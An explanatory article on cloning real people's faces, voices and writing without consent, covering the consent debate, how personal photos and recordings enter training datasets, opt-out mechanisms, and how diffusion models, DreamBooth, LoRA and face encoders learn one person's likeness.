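# Unauthorised Cloning of People from Public Photos, Recordings and Writing

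## What does it mean to clone a person without permission?

A clone is an imitation of an identifiable real person's face, voice or writing, made by a generative model, which is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or sound. The word also covers a model set up to produce such imitations on demand. Many people agree to be cloned. Actors license their voices to software companies, and busy people let a program draft email in their style. Cloning is unauthorised when someone makes a clone from a person's photos, recordings or writing, often already online, without that person's agreement.

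A hypothetical schoolteacher has 200 public photos on social media, mostly of holidays and school trips. She once gave a ten-minute interview to a local podcast. Years ago she kept a blog, which she has half forgotten and never took down. Hardly anyone outside her town knows her name.

From the photos, someone could make pictures or a short video of her in places she has never been. From the podcast, they could make her voice read out any sentence they typed. Ten minutes of audio is more than enough, since models could clone a voice from fifteen seconds by 2020, according to *Mimetic AI Systems*, a conference paper on AI impersonation (Bukingolts, 2025). From the blog, they could generate text in her style, such as an email to parents or opinions on subjects she never wrote about. Using all three, they could make a video of her giving a statement she never gave, in words she might well have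 chosen.

### How a model comes to imitate someone

A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a developer runs an enormous number of examples through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the output fits the examples better. For text, according to ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), software cuts the writing into small units called tokens, and the model learns statistical relationships among trillions of them. The result is a base model, which can draw a convincing smile or finish an English sentence but may contain no information about the teacher.

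Someone can make a base model imitate her in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, here her photos, podcast or posts. This changes the model's weights so that it can imitate her repeatedly. The second is reference conditioning, also called zero-shot cloning, which needs no further training. The user gives the finished model a photo, a clip or a page of her writing along with a request, and the model works from that sample.

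Reference conditioning matters a lot for people who are not famous. Celebrities appear in training data often enough that a model may be able to imitate them from the name alone, which is unlikely to work for the teacher. But Bukingolts points out that users can also get models to impersonate people who are absent from the training data, because a model that has learned the general patterns of faces, voices and prose can apply them to a new sample. So even if every developer left her photos out of training, a stranger with one good picture of her could still make a clone.

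### Lookalikes, parodies and borrowed styles

A stranger who happens to have the teacher's face is a lookalike. Nobody copied anything, and the stranger has every right to look that way. Models can also produce lookalikes. If a user requests a picture of a teacher at a whiteboard, the woman in it will probably resemble somebody by chance. The picture is a clone if the user aimed at a particular woman by supplying her photo or name.

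Parody is a different sort of category because it describes an imitation's purpose rather than how it was made. A pupil who draws the teacher as a dragon has made a parody but not a clone, while one who generates a realistic video of her setting nine hours of homework has made both. People usually excuse parody because the audience knows it is a joke, but realism makes the joke harder to recognise. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic Models*, observe that people see a crude imitation as caricature and attribute its oddities to the machine, but attribute the oddities of a usually accurate imitation to the person. The same mistake can therefore do more damage to a person's reputation when the clone is better.

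Copying a style is harder to distinguish from cloning a person. Someone who turns a family photo into a picture in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house, copies a way of drawing but does not impersonate any particular animator. Bukingolts still counts this as impersonating a "proxy figure", the paper's term for an entity that stands in for the people whose work created the style. That is probably too broad. Artists have real grievances about copied styles, but a picture in an artist's style does not show the artist doing or saying anything.

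In writing, it is hard to separate cloning a person from borrowing their style, because style is most of what there is to imitate. A recipe written in a teacher's chatty rhythm borrows her style, but an email that parents would think she wrote is a clone. The software may do exactly the same thing in both cases, and the only difference is whether the text passes as her own words.

### Who imitates whom

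McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one person's data to simulate how that person would behave in new situations. They wrote before voice and image cloning were everyday tools, and had in mind examples such as chess engines trained to play like a particular grandmaster. They distinguish four roles: the target, whom the model imitates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who deals with it. They set deepfakes somewhat apart because a faked video is fixed in advance, while a mimetic model responds to whatever happens next.

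In one example, the tutor whom all the parents ask for falls ill, and the owner of the tutoring service substitutes a model of the tutor. If the parents are just as happy, the owner may wonder why the service still needs that tutor or any of the others. The tutor is at risk because nobody else teaches the same way, whereas most worries about automation concern people who do generic work.

Bukingolts loosens the definition so that it also covers models that work from a sample at the moment of use, and with them most of what people now call deepfakes and voice clones. The paper then sorts impersonations by who operates the system, whom it imitates and who sees the result. It calls an imitation "contained" when only the operator sees it. Applied to the teacher, the possibilities look like this:

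| Operator | Target | Who sees or hears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Herself | Only she does | She listens to a draft speech in her own cloned voice |
| The teacher | Herself | Other people | A model answers routine email in her style |
| Someone else | The teacher | Only the operator | A former pupil builds a chatbot from her blog and talks to it in private |
| Someone else | The teacher | The teacher | A blackmailer sends her a faked photo of herself |
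| Someone else | The teacher | Other people | A parent gets a phone call in her voice |

When she operates the model herself, consent is hardly an issue, though the people who get her email might want to know who wrote it. The blackmail and the phone call are plainly wrong, and would be with any technology.

A private chatbot is a difficult case because it deceives nobody and doesn't harm the reputation of the person it imitates, yet many people would still hate to learn that one existed. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give a reason to take that reaction seriously. In ordinary life, finding out what moves someone means revealing something of yourself, and you rarely get a second try. A person who can rehearse a job interview or a first date with a model of the other person avoids both limits without the other person knowing. The researchers think this raises a question of consent even if the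 model's creator used only public data that the target knew about.

### Four stages at which permission can be missing

The teacher's agreement can be missing at any of four points in a clone's history, usually with different people responsible for each.

1. **Collection.** Someone copies the photos, the podcast or the blog from where she put them. This may be a program that gathers pages by the billion, or one person saving pictures by hand.
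2. **Training of the base model.** A developer uses the copies, among a vast number of others, to set the weights.
3. **Adaptation to one person.** Someone fine-tunes a model on her material, or gives it to a finished model as a reference. Only at this stage does the work become about her in particular.
4. **Use or publication.** Someone makes the clone say or do a specific thing, and perhaps shows it to others.

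Not every clone passes through all four. Someone who feeds a single holiday photo of a woman to an image model has done the collecting and adapting without permission, but the model may not have been trained on anything of hers.

Consent at one stage also doesn't carry over to the next. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) imagine a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and agrees to its use for audiobooks. The same model could also produce hate speech or a political endorsement in that voice. They call this the scope problem, because people can't give informed consent to outputs that nobody can list in advance. They also describe a temporality problem, which is that European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but once a model has been trained on someone's data, removing its influence from the weights is very hard. A reference photo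 leaves no such trace in the model, but other people may already have the pictures made from it.

### Does publishing something amount to consent?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced this question when it launched an image generator called Muse Image on 7 July 2026. TechRepublic's *Meta's Muse Image Explained* describes how users could tag a public Instagram account in a request and the system would draw on that account's photos. This made reference conditioning available in a mass-market app. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that any adult's public account was eligible. Account holders got no notice when someone made a picture of them, and those who objected had to opt out.

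Meta replied to critics that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, was not satisfied and said that only a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" would do, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature, conceding in an update to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". The photos were already public, and the dispute was over whether that made them available for this use.

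There is a respectable case that AI developers don't need permission to learn from material people have made public. Search engines have always copied public pages without asking, and people learn from strangers' blogs without owing them anything. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, asked in a letter in The Batch, an AI newsletter, whether AI systems should be allowed to learn from data that anyone online can read for free. *Fair Learning*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that they generally should, even when the data is under copyright. Daniel Castro, in a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, extends the argument to personal data. Castro argues that models trained only on licensed archives would handle dialect and informal speech badly, and that strict countries would lose the industry to lenient ones. On this view, it is better to let developers learn from the open web and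 to regulate harmful outputs.

In a dispute over the copying of public LinkedIn profiles, a US court warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may collect the data risked creating "information monopolies" (quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). People who object to such collection can opt out, which the blogger John Gruber considers fair. Louie Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, replied to Gruber that being free to access does not make the public web free to use.

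In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) provides a theoretical basis for Mantia's complaint. She argues that every social setting has norms about what people may reveal and where that information may go next. In her view, privacy depends on respecting these norms and has little to do with secrecy. A doctor, for example, may discuss a patient's rash with a specialist but not with the patient's boss. The norms still apply in public. Whether a flow of information respects them depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

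The answers to those questions change when someone gives the teacher's holiday photos to an image model. She posted them for friends, colleagues and the odd curious stranger to look at. Now the recipient is different, and so are the terms, since the photos are being used to make new pictures of her. Arguably even the kind of information has changed, from a record of a trip to a pattern for her face. Letting people see the photos does not mean she agreed to this use. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI systems in general: legitimate access to information does not settle whether transferring it into another context is legitimate.

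*The Great Scrape*, a California Law Review article on the mass copying of web data, criticises the word "public". The word can mean that something is widely known, or that an authority has designated it for general use, as with a public record. It can also mean merely "not private", but that assumes what is in dispute. The teacher's photos are neither widely known nor officially designated. People can view them, but she has been protected so far because nobody was looking. The article also cites studies in which people who wanted to share things on social media were reluctant to let others download or modify them.

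Timing is a further problem for the consent theory. Consent requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, and voice and text cloning did not exist when the teacher wrote her blog. Fuller privacy notices would not have fixed this. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that notice and consent fail anyway, because they assume that people can grasp all the relevant facts when they click.

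Contextual integrity is vulnerable to changing norms, though, because it uses existing norms to decide what is proper. Castro notes that society adapted to photography and to search engines. If everyone came to expect cloning, a theory based only on expectations would offer little reason to object to it. That may be why Nissenbaum's later paper calls for substantive rules for each setting, which people would have to argue for and not just observe. The critics don't want to block all access to public material, either. *The Great Scrape* concedes that a general ban on scraping would hobble the internet and take a valuable tool from journalists and researchers.

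Much of this argument concerns collection and base training, the first two stages, where the case for open learning is strongest. In a 2025 letter to the White House, quoted in Sloan's *Availability of inputs* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its models "extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" from works and do not replicate them. That is a fair enough description of what one old blog contributes to a model trained on trillions of tokens, but a poor one of fine-tuning a model on that blog alone to reproduce the woman who wrote it. Someone could accept everything Castro says about training and still want a rule against such fine-tuning. Castro's own proposal to police outputs might supply one, but the report is mainly concerned with outputs that leak private information, and a clone of the teacher could also hurt her by saying something entirely made up.

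## How do people's photos, recordings and writing get into training data?

The schoolteacher's photos end up in a training set because programs copy billions of web pages, including the ones her photos are on. The people who turn those pages into training data aren't looking for her, and they look at almost none of the pages.

Collecting pictures usually starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. A saved page holds the address of each picture on it, often with a short description called alt text, which site owners write for people who can't see the picture. Dataset builders extract each address with its description, which they use as a caption. They download the pictures, discard duplicates and anything their software marks as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable, and publish the rest.

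People who compile image datasets usually publish a table of web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model runs a script that downloads each picture from its address. A photo of a teacher on her school's website could therefore reach thousands of strangers' computers without any of those strangers visiting the school's page.

The best-known dataset of this kind is LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION built from Common Crawl. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and text, 2.32 billion of them in English. LAION used a model called CLIP to remove pairs whose caption did not match the picture. It also warned against using the dataset in finished products without careful study. The image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were nevertheless all trained on parts of it.

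Writing takes fewer steps to prepare because text needs no caption. Software extracts the words from a web page, filters out junk and repeats, and adds the rest to the training data. The teacher's forgotten blog is the sort of page it keeps. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit by Elazar and colleagues that documented personal information in C4 and The Pile, two widely used collections of web text.

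### Faces, passports and CVs

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of what such datasets hold about ordinary people. It audits DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs drawn from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Users had downloaded CommonPool or its subsets more than two million times. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, but it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B.

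Because 12.8 billion pictures are too many to look through, the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of them, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to flag names and identity numbers in the captions and in any text visible in the pictures, then checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

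Hong and colleagues were cautious in counting CVs. Their keyword search found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They counted a CV only if they could find its owner online, such as on LinkedIn, with at least three matching facts, which left 168. From these, they estimated that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 CVs of real people who can be found online. Some CVs included details of people other than the applicant, such as referees' contact details or children's dates of birth.

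CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring faces. A program marked the areas where it detected a face, and the download script blurred them. To test this, the auditors ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It detected faces in about 19,000, including 1,445 in which the first program had detected none. The auditors checked those 1,445 themselves and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes.

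The face-blurring tool has a miss rate of very roughly one in twenty, which isn't bad for a free tool. But it left every face unblurred in 854 of 100,000 pictures, which scales to about 109 million in the full 12.8 billion. The researchers put the range at 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, too small to be much use to someone who wanted to clone the person, but others were large and clear. A bigger weakness is that users can switch the blurring off, and the published face locations then show them where the faces are.

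Many of the pictures also came from sites other than the ones where their owners had posted them. Of the 168 CVs, 54 came from a Microsoft Bing address and 53 from Pinterest's image servers. One man had apparently posted his military document, which included a social security number, on his own social media account, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site. Deleting his post would not have removed that copy.

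### The children in LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch (2024) searched LAION-5B for photos of children. It reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in June 2024 and, in Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), 190 of Australian children in July. For each report it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 entries. Some captions identified the children. One photo showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names, ages and preschool in Perth.

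Few people had ever seen most of these photos, and the group could not find them through an ordinary online search. Some came from family blogs or school websites. The dataset even included a frame from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results. Obscurity had protected these families, much as it protects the teacher, until a program collected images in bulk without needing to search for anyone.

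By then LAION-5B was already offline for another reason. LAION had withdrawn it in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, many of which probably no longer worked, and 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent. LAION says it could confirm private information at only some of the 399 links but removed them all to be safe.

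Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that the children's photos had been removed from the dataset and called this a positive step. The group had by then found photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. It took a well-known organisation about three months to get the photos removed from one dataset, and models trained on the old version kept whatever they had learned.

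### Voices and video

*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined 175 audio datasets used in research papers from 2023 and 2024. Only 24% of the speech datasets came from web scraping. Many of the others came from volunteers reading old books aloud for LibriVox, a free audiobook project, and the largest held 400,000 hours of European Parliament recordings. But YouTube was the most common source across all 175 datasets, and the researchers judged that much of the material was probably included without its creators' knowledge or consent.

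Podcasts are especially easy to collect because podcasters publish a feed that lists every episode for apps to download. *SPARC* (2026) describes a research collection of over 1.1 million English episodes gathered from such feeds in two months of 2020. If the teacher's interview came out that spring, it could well be in that collection.

Software now transcribes recordings for use as training data, which people used to do by hand. *Emilia2* (2026) describes a dataset of 229,000 hours in 41 languages, taken from podcasts, livestreams, interviews and other internet sources. The software used to build it separates voices from music, works out who is speaking when, cuts the recording into pieces, discards poor audio and suspected synthetic speech, and transcribes the rest, so that each piece of speech is paired with its text. It also labels some pieces with the speaker's accent, mood and apparent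 age.

The builders of Emilia2 write that public access alone "is not treated as consent", and they plan to release links and annotations and to apply removal requests to later versions. Their position on consent is better than the reasoning in *EgoSpeak* (2025), a smaller project that chose YouTube podcasts and interviews because the participants had probably agreed to be recorded and shared. That agreement doesn't cover training a speech model. But Emilia2's builders have already trained two models on their recordings, so removal requests can affect only later versions of the dataset and future models.

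Video has grown fastest. For *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) extracted 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl and downloaded 80 million of the videos, totalling 13.5 million hours. About 97% came from YouTube, and the largest category was "People & Blogs". They added no safety filter during collection, reasoning that the platforms already moderate uploads. But moderators remove illegal and abusive material and have no reason to remove a harmless family video, so moderation doesn't protect the privacy of the people in it.

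Outsiders can inspect only some training datasets. Agnew and colleagues counted 77 proprietary datasets in the papers they read, and 61 of them had never been released. *The Artist is Present* (2025) describes commercial audio generators that can closely imitate particular artists, though the companies that make them don't fully disclose their training data.

People mostly can't tell whether a finished model was trained on a particular recording of them. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) reports that tests for this are unreliable for individual samples, though weak signals from even a fairly small collection can add up to good evidence. A newer method in *AudioTrace* (2026) still has limited reliability for one recording, and it needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. A podcaster with a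 hundred episodes might be able to prove that a model was trained on them, but someone with one recorded interview probably could not.

### Why a model knows some people by name

A model may be unable to draw someone on request even if their photo is in its training data. It learns to connect a name with a face when thousands of captions contain the name and the pictures have little in common except the face. A single photo of a teacher captioned "sports day" doesn't link her face to her name. Even if the caption did name her, one example among billions would barely change the model's weights.

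Hong and colleagues searched their CommonPool sample for about 48,000 well-known living people and found about 113,000 entries that mentioned them. That averages between two and three captions per person in the sample, or well over two thousand in the full dataset. The mentions were very unevenly spread, with Donald Trump's name appearing more than twice as often as anyone else's. Between a president and an ordinary teacher, there must be a point at which a name appears often enough for a model to produce the person's likeness when prompted with it. Local politicians or minor YouTubers may be near that point.

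A model can also memorise a training picture and reproduce it almost exactly, instead of making a new picture of the same person. Hong and colleagues recount that in 2023 Carlini and colleagues recovered more than a thousand training pictures from several image models. With Stable Diffusion and Imagen, a caption from the training data was sometimes enough to produce a near-copy of its picture. Other researchers found that further training could increase this leakage, and they recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion without having the captions.

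When Human Rights Watch raised the risk, LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. That is hard to reconcile with the near-copies of training pictures produced by Stable Diffusion, which trained on part of LAION-5B. Still, the thousand pictures recovered from several models are very few compared with the billions in a large training set, and models are most likely to memorise pictures that occur many times. Memorisation is a privacy risk for a medical photo or a passport, but it hardly matters for cloning, because anyone who wants to clone the teacher can start from her photos directly.

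### Why staying out of the data does not prevent cloning

Even if the teacher had never been in any dataset, a base model would have learned from images of other people what faces have in common. Her own photos, used for fine-tuning or as a reference, would supply the features particular to her. Human Rights Watch says that a model trained on images of some real children can produce convincing clones of any child from a handful of photos, or even one.

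Tests of Emilia2 give some idea of how well this works for voices. The researchers gave their two models a short reference clip of each speaker and a script to read in that voice. They had excluded the test recordings and any duplicates from the training data. Software scored how closely the output matched the speaker. Both models scored 0.84 in Chinese, against 0.88 for genuine recordings of the same people. In English the better one scored 0.79, against 0.85. Other recordings of some speakers may have been in the training data, so this is not a perfect test on unfamiliar voices, but the models did not need to be trained on the test recordings themselves.

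The teacher has good reasons to want her photos removed from a dataset. Removal would stop the dataset from spreading her personal details any further and prevent future models from memorising her pictures. In the unlikely event that she became famous, it might also help keep those models from learning her name. But it would not stop a pupil who saves her profile picture, and that is the person most likely to clone her.

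### Opt-outs and who obeys them

The oldest way to refuse collection is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should not visit. Only the operator can edit it. The teacher does not control the file on a social network or her school's website, and may not control the one on her own blog if a company hosts it.

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt files, but users of a dataset later download the pictures themselves, and the same protection may not apply. Lee and colleagues studied the 50 web domains that supply the most English-captioned pictures in a sample of CommonPool. Among pictures from sites whose robots.txt file named GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that banned it completely, but among pictures from sites with a general rule for all crawlers, only 3.9% came from sites whose rule was a complete ban. A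 ban on GPTBot doesn't cover someone running CommonPool's download script, because the script doesn't identify itself as GPTBot. According to Hong and colleagues, the script doesn't check robots.txt at all, although it does obey a refusal attached to an individual picture.

Most sites added their AI restrictions from 2023 onwards, after the last snapshot used to build CommonPool. Lee and colleagues found about 353,000 pictures in their sample from sites whose files now mention Common Crawl's crawler, usually to ban it. They suspect that the owners changed their minds after Common Crawl had archived their pages. CommonPool still links to those sites. Terms of service did not keep pictures out either. About 60% of the pictures from the top 50 domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

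People can also ask for their data to be removed from the dataset itself. Hugging Face, the company that hosts CommonPool, works with a service that lets them search for their data and request its removal. To use it, the teacher would have to know that CommonPool exists and suspect that she is in it, then repeat the process for every other dataset. When one person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION stored no images. European data protection law gives people stronger rights to demand deletion, but they still have to know whom to ask.

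LAION usually advises people to take the picture off the web. This helps when a dataset is only a list of links, because deleting the original breaks the link for everyone who comes later. *EgoSpeak* published only YouTube IDs for this reason. But the picture's caption stays in LAION's table, possibly with the teacher's name in it, and anyone who downloaded the picture earlier still has it. LAION has published a way for holders of the old LAION-5B to remove the withdrawn entries from their copies and has urged them to use it, but doing so is voluntary.

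Dataset builders are also becoming less willing to depend on links, because links break. *ViMix-14M* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) offers about 14 million video-text pairs as a ready-made download, partly to spare researchers from dead links. LAION used to stress that it offered links and no images. For its new video dataset, it has stored the 80 million videos themselves. It forbids commercial use but lets research institutions that accept its terms download the videos. If the teacher appears in one of those videos and gets it taken off YouTube, the stored copies will remain.

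## How does an image or video model learn one person's face?

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise, random speckle like the static on an old television. During training, software adds noise to real pictures and the model learns to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the model's predictions to remove it a little at a time.

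Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could produce high-quality images. In each round of training, the software takes a picture, $x_0$, and picks a noise level, $t$, at random from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise). Then it mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the noise, with one random number for every value in the picture, and $x_t$ is the noisy result. The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so it sets how much of the picture survives. The model takes in $x_t$ and guesses the noise. The training loss measures how wrong the guesses are:

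$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,\varepsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The term $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ is the model's guess at the noise, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $c$ is the caption turned into numbers. Ho and colleagues did not use captions, but text-to-image models do. The double bars and the small 2 mean that the software subtracts the guess from the true noise, squares the differences and adds them up. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many pictures, captions, noise patterns and noise levels. Training adjusts the weights to make $L$ smaller.

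No model can recover the exact noise from one noisy picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best it can do is predict the average of the noise that might be there. That prediction implies an estimate of the picture underneath, which at high noise levels is a blur of everything that fits the caption. During generation, the software removes part of the predicted noise, mixes in a little fresh noise and repeats. With each step fewer pictures remain possible, and the blur sharpens into one of them. If the caption is "a teacher at a whiteboard", the result is some plausible teacher, so someone who wants to clone a particular teacher has to steer the process towards her face.

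Video models do this for many frames together. Many newer systems use a closely related method called flow matching, which also turns noise into pictures step by step.

### A new word or new weights

Describing the teacher in the caption won't work, because any description short enough to type fits thousands of other women. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) tried this with objects, asking people to describe each one in up to 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate it. Pictures generated from the descriptions had the most obvious features but lacked finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot.

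Textual inversion represents the subject with a made-up word. A text-to-image model turns each word of a caption into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Textual inversion searches for an embedding for the new word that makes "a photo of" that word fit three to five pictures of the subject. The search minimises the same loss used to train the model, but it changes only the new word's embedding and leaves the model's weights alone. A user can then put the word in other captions to request an oil painting of the subject or a photo of it on a beach.

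This method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps what it learned before, but the new word can only point to something the model could already draw. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which Google researchers published in the same month, changes the weights instead. It also starts with three to five pictures. It captions each one with a rare word and a general noun, such as "a [V] woman" for the teacher, and then fine-tunes the whole model.

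Fine-tuning on so few pictures can damage the model in two ways. It may gradually forget how to draw other members of the same class, so that every "woman" starts to look like the teacher. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift. The model may also keep returning to the poses and angles in the training photos, which defeats the purpose of putting her somewhere new. They therefore add a second term to the loss, called the prior-preservation term:

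$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\lVert \hat x_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\varepsilon,\,c)-x\rVert^2 + \lambda\, w_{t'}\lVert \hat x_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{pr}+\sigma_{t'}\varepsilon',\,c_{pr})-x_{pr}\rVert^2\,\right]$$

In the first half, $x$ is the teacher's photo, $c$ is its caption, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. This version of the model predicts the clean picture, $\hat x_\theta$, which is equivalent to predicting the noise. The factor $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts.

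The second half does the same for $x_{pr}$, a picture the original model made from the plain caption $c_{pr}$, "a woman", with its own noise, $\varepsilon'$, and noise level, $t'$. This trains the model to keep drawing women in general as it did before while it learns one specific woman. $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the balance between the two halves.

The second term provides this protection, but *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that it often makes the output less like the subject.

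Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with textual inversion on 30 subjects, of which 21 were objects and nine were pets or similar. They used software to score how alike two images were. Different real photos of the same subject scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.67 for DreamBooth's pictures and 0.57 for textual inversion's. Human judges found DreamBooth's pictures truer to the subject 68% of the time and textual inversion's 22% of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about cloning a person, because people are much fussier about faces than about objects such as backpacks.

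### Why the files became small

A DreamBooth model is a complete altered copy of the base model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by storing only the change, in compressed form. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter all of them. LoRA freezes the matrix, $W$, and adds the product of two thin ones:

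$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 768 rows and 4 columns, and $A$ has 4 rows and 768 columns, together they have 6,144 entries, about 1% as many as $W$. Their product is a full 768 by 768 grid, so every entry of $W$ can change, but only in patterns that four columns and four rows can express. This is a rank-4 update. It works because a model that already draws faces well needs only a narrow adjustment to draw one particular face.

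The smaller files made clones much easier to share. The base model in Gal and colleagues' experiments had 1.4 billion weights, which would fill about 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A file one per cent of that size would be 28 megabytes, roughly the size of ten phone photos. Anyone who has the base model can add such a file and make pictures of the person without having her photos or training anything. Public sharing sites came to host many models of real people. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes LoRA as a common way to adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to one subject.

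### Giving the model a face at the moment of use

Encoder methods remove the need to train a model on each new person. A developer trains an extra component once, on pictures of many people, and it learns to turn any face into a signal that the image model can use. IP-Adapter was an early example. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that IP-Adapter gave diffusion models a way to take in a picture separately from the text, and that later face methods built on it.

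*InstantID* (2024) specialises in faces and can make a portrait from just one photo in seconds. A face-recognition model turns the photo into an embedding that stays much the same across different pictures of one person. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) explains that InstantID combines this embedding with the positions of five points on the face. The embedding supplies the identity, and the points help control where the features go.

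In InstantID, the embedding mixes identity with traits such as age and gender, which makes it hard to edit one facial attribute without changing others. It also carries over any biases in the face-recognition model. A single photo can't show the other side of someone's head, so later encoders such as PhotoMaker accept several photos of the same person.

| Method | What it changes | Photos needed | Time per new person | Resemblance |
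|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | The numbers for one new word | 3–5 | About five times as many training steps as DreamBooth | Lower than DreamBooth, in tests on objects and pets |
| DreamBooth | All the weights | 3–5 | About five minutes on 2022 hardware | Higher, but the model may copy the poses in the photos |
| LoRA | Small additions to the weights | A small set | Still needs training, but adjusts far fewer numbers | Often good, though it varies by person and can lower image quality |
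| Encoder | Nothing | One or a few | Seconds | Can be good for the face, often weaker for build and clothes |

Users of the newest commercial systems don't even need a separate encoder. They attach a photo to a written request, a method Ren and colleagues call in-context identity. Meta briefly offered this form of reference conditioning for public Instagram accounts.

### How researchers measure resemblance

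To score a clone, researchers usually run the real face and the generated one through a face-recognition model and compare the embeddings, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and two strangers usually score near 0. Real pictures of the same person don't reach 1, because light, angle and expression all affect the embedding. In *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report by the video company HeyGen, real footage of people talking scored 0.861 against a reference image of the same person.

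These scores depend heavily on which face-recognition model produces them. In one comparison in *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), the same generated faces scored 0.47 with ArcFace and 0.66 with FaceNet. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same face-recognition model and the same kind of reference photo.

The choice of reference photo can change which method scores higher. *BEACON* (2026) compares two ways of making video of a particular person. The older one scored higher, 82.6% to 79.0%, when the reference photo showed a neutral expression, but the newer one scored higher when the photo showed the same emotion as the video. A generator that pastes the reference face into every scene can score very well, even if the expression doesn't fit the scene. *AnyPhoto* (2026) tests for this "copy-paste" bias by also comparing the output with a second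 real photo that the generator never received.

The face is only part of how people recognise each other. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a method called InfiniteYou scored a high 0.75 for the face but came last of 14 systems on whole-person appearance, which covers things like build and clothing. Human ratings of faces also don't always match the software's scores. HeyGen's raters gave the video system OmniHuman 1.5 a 4.70 out of 5 for identity and its rival Kling O3 Pro only 4.18, although Kling had the higher face score from the software, 0.838 against 0.732.

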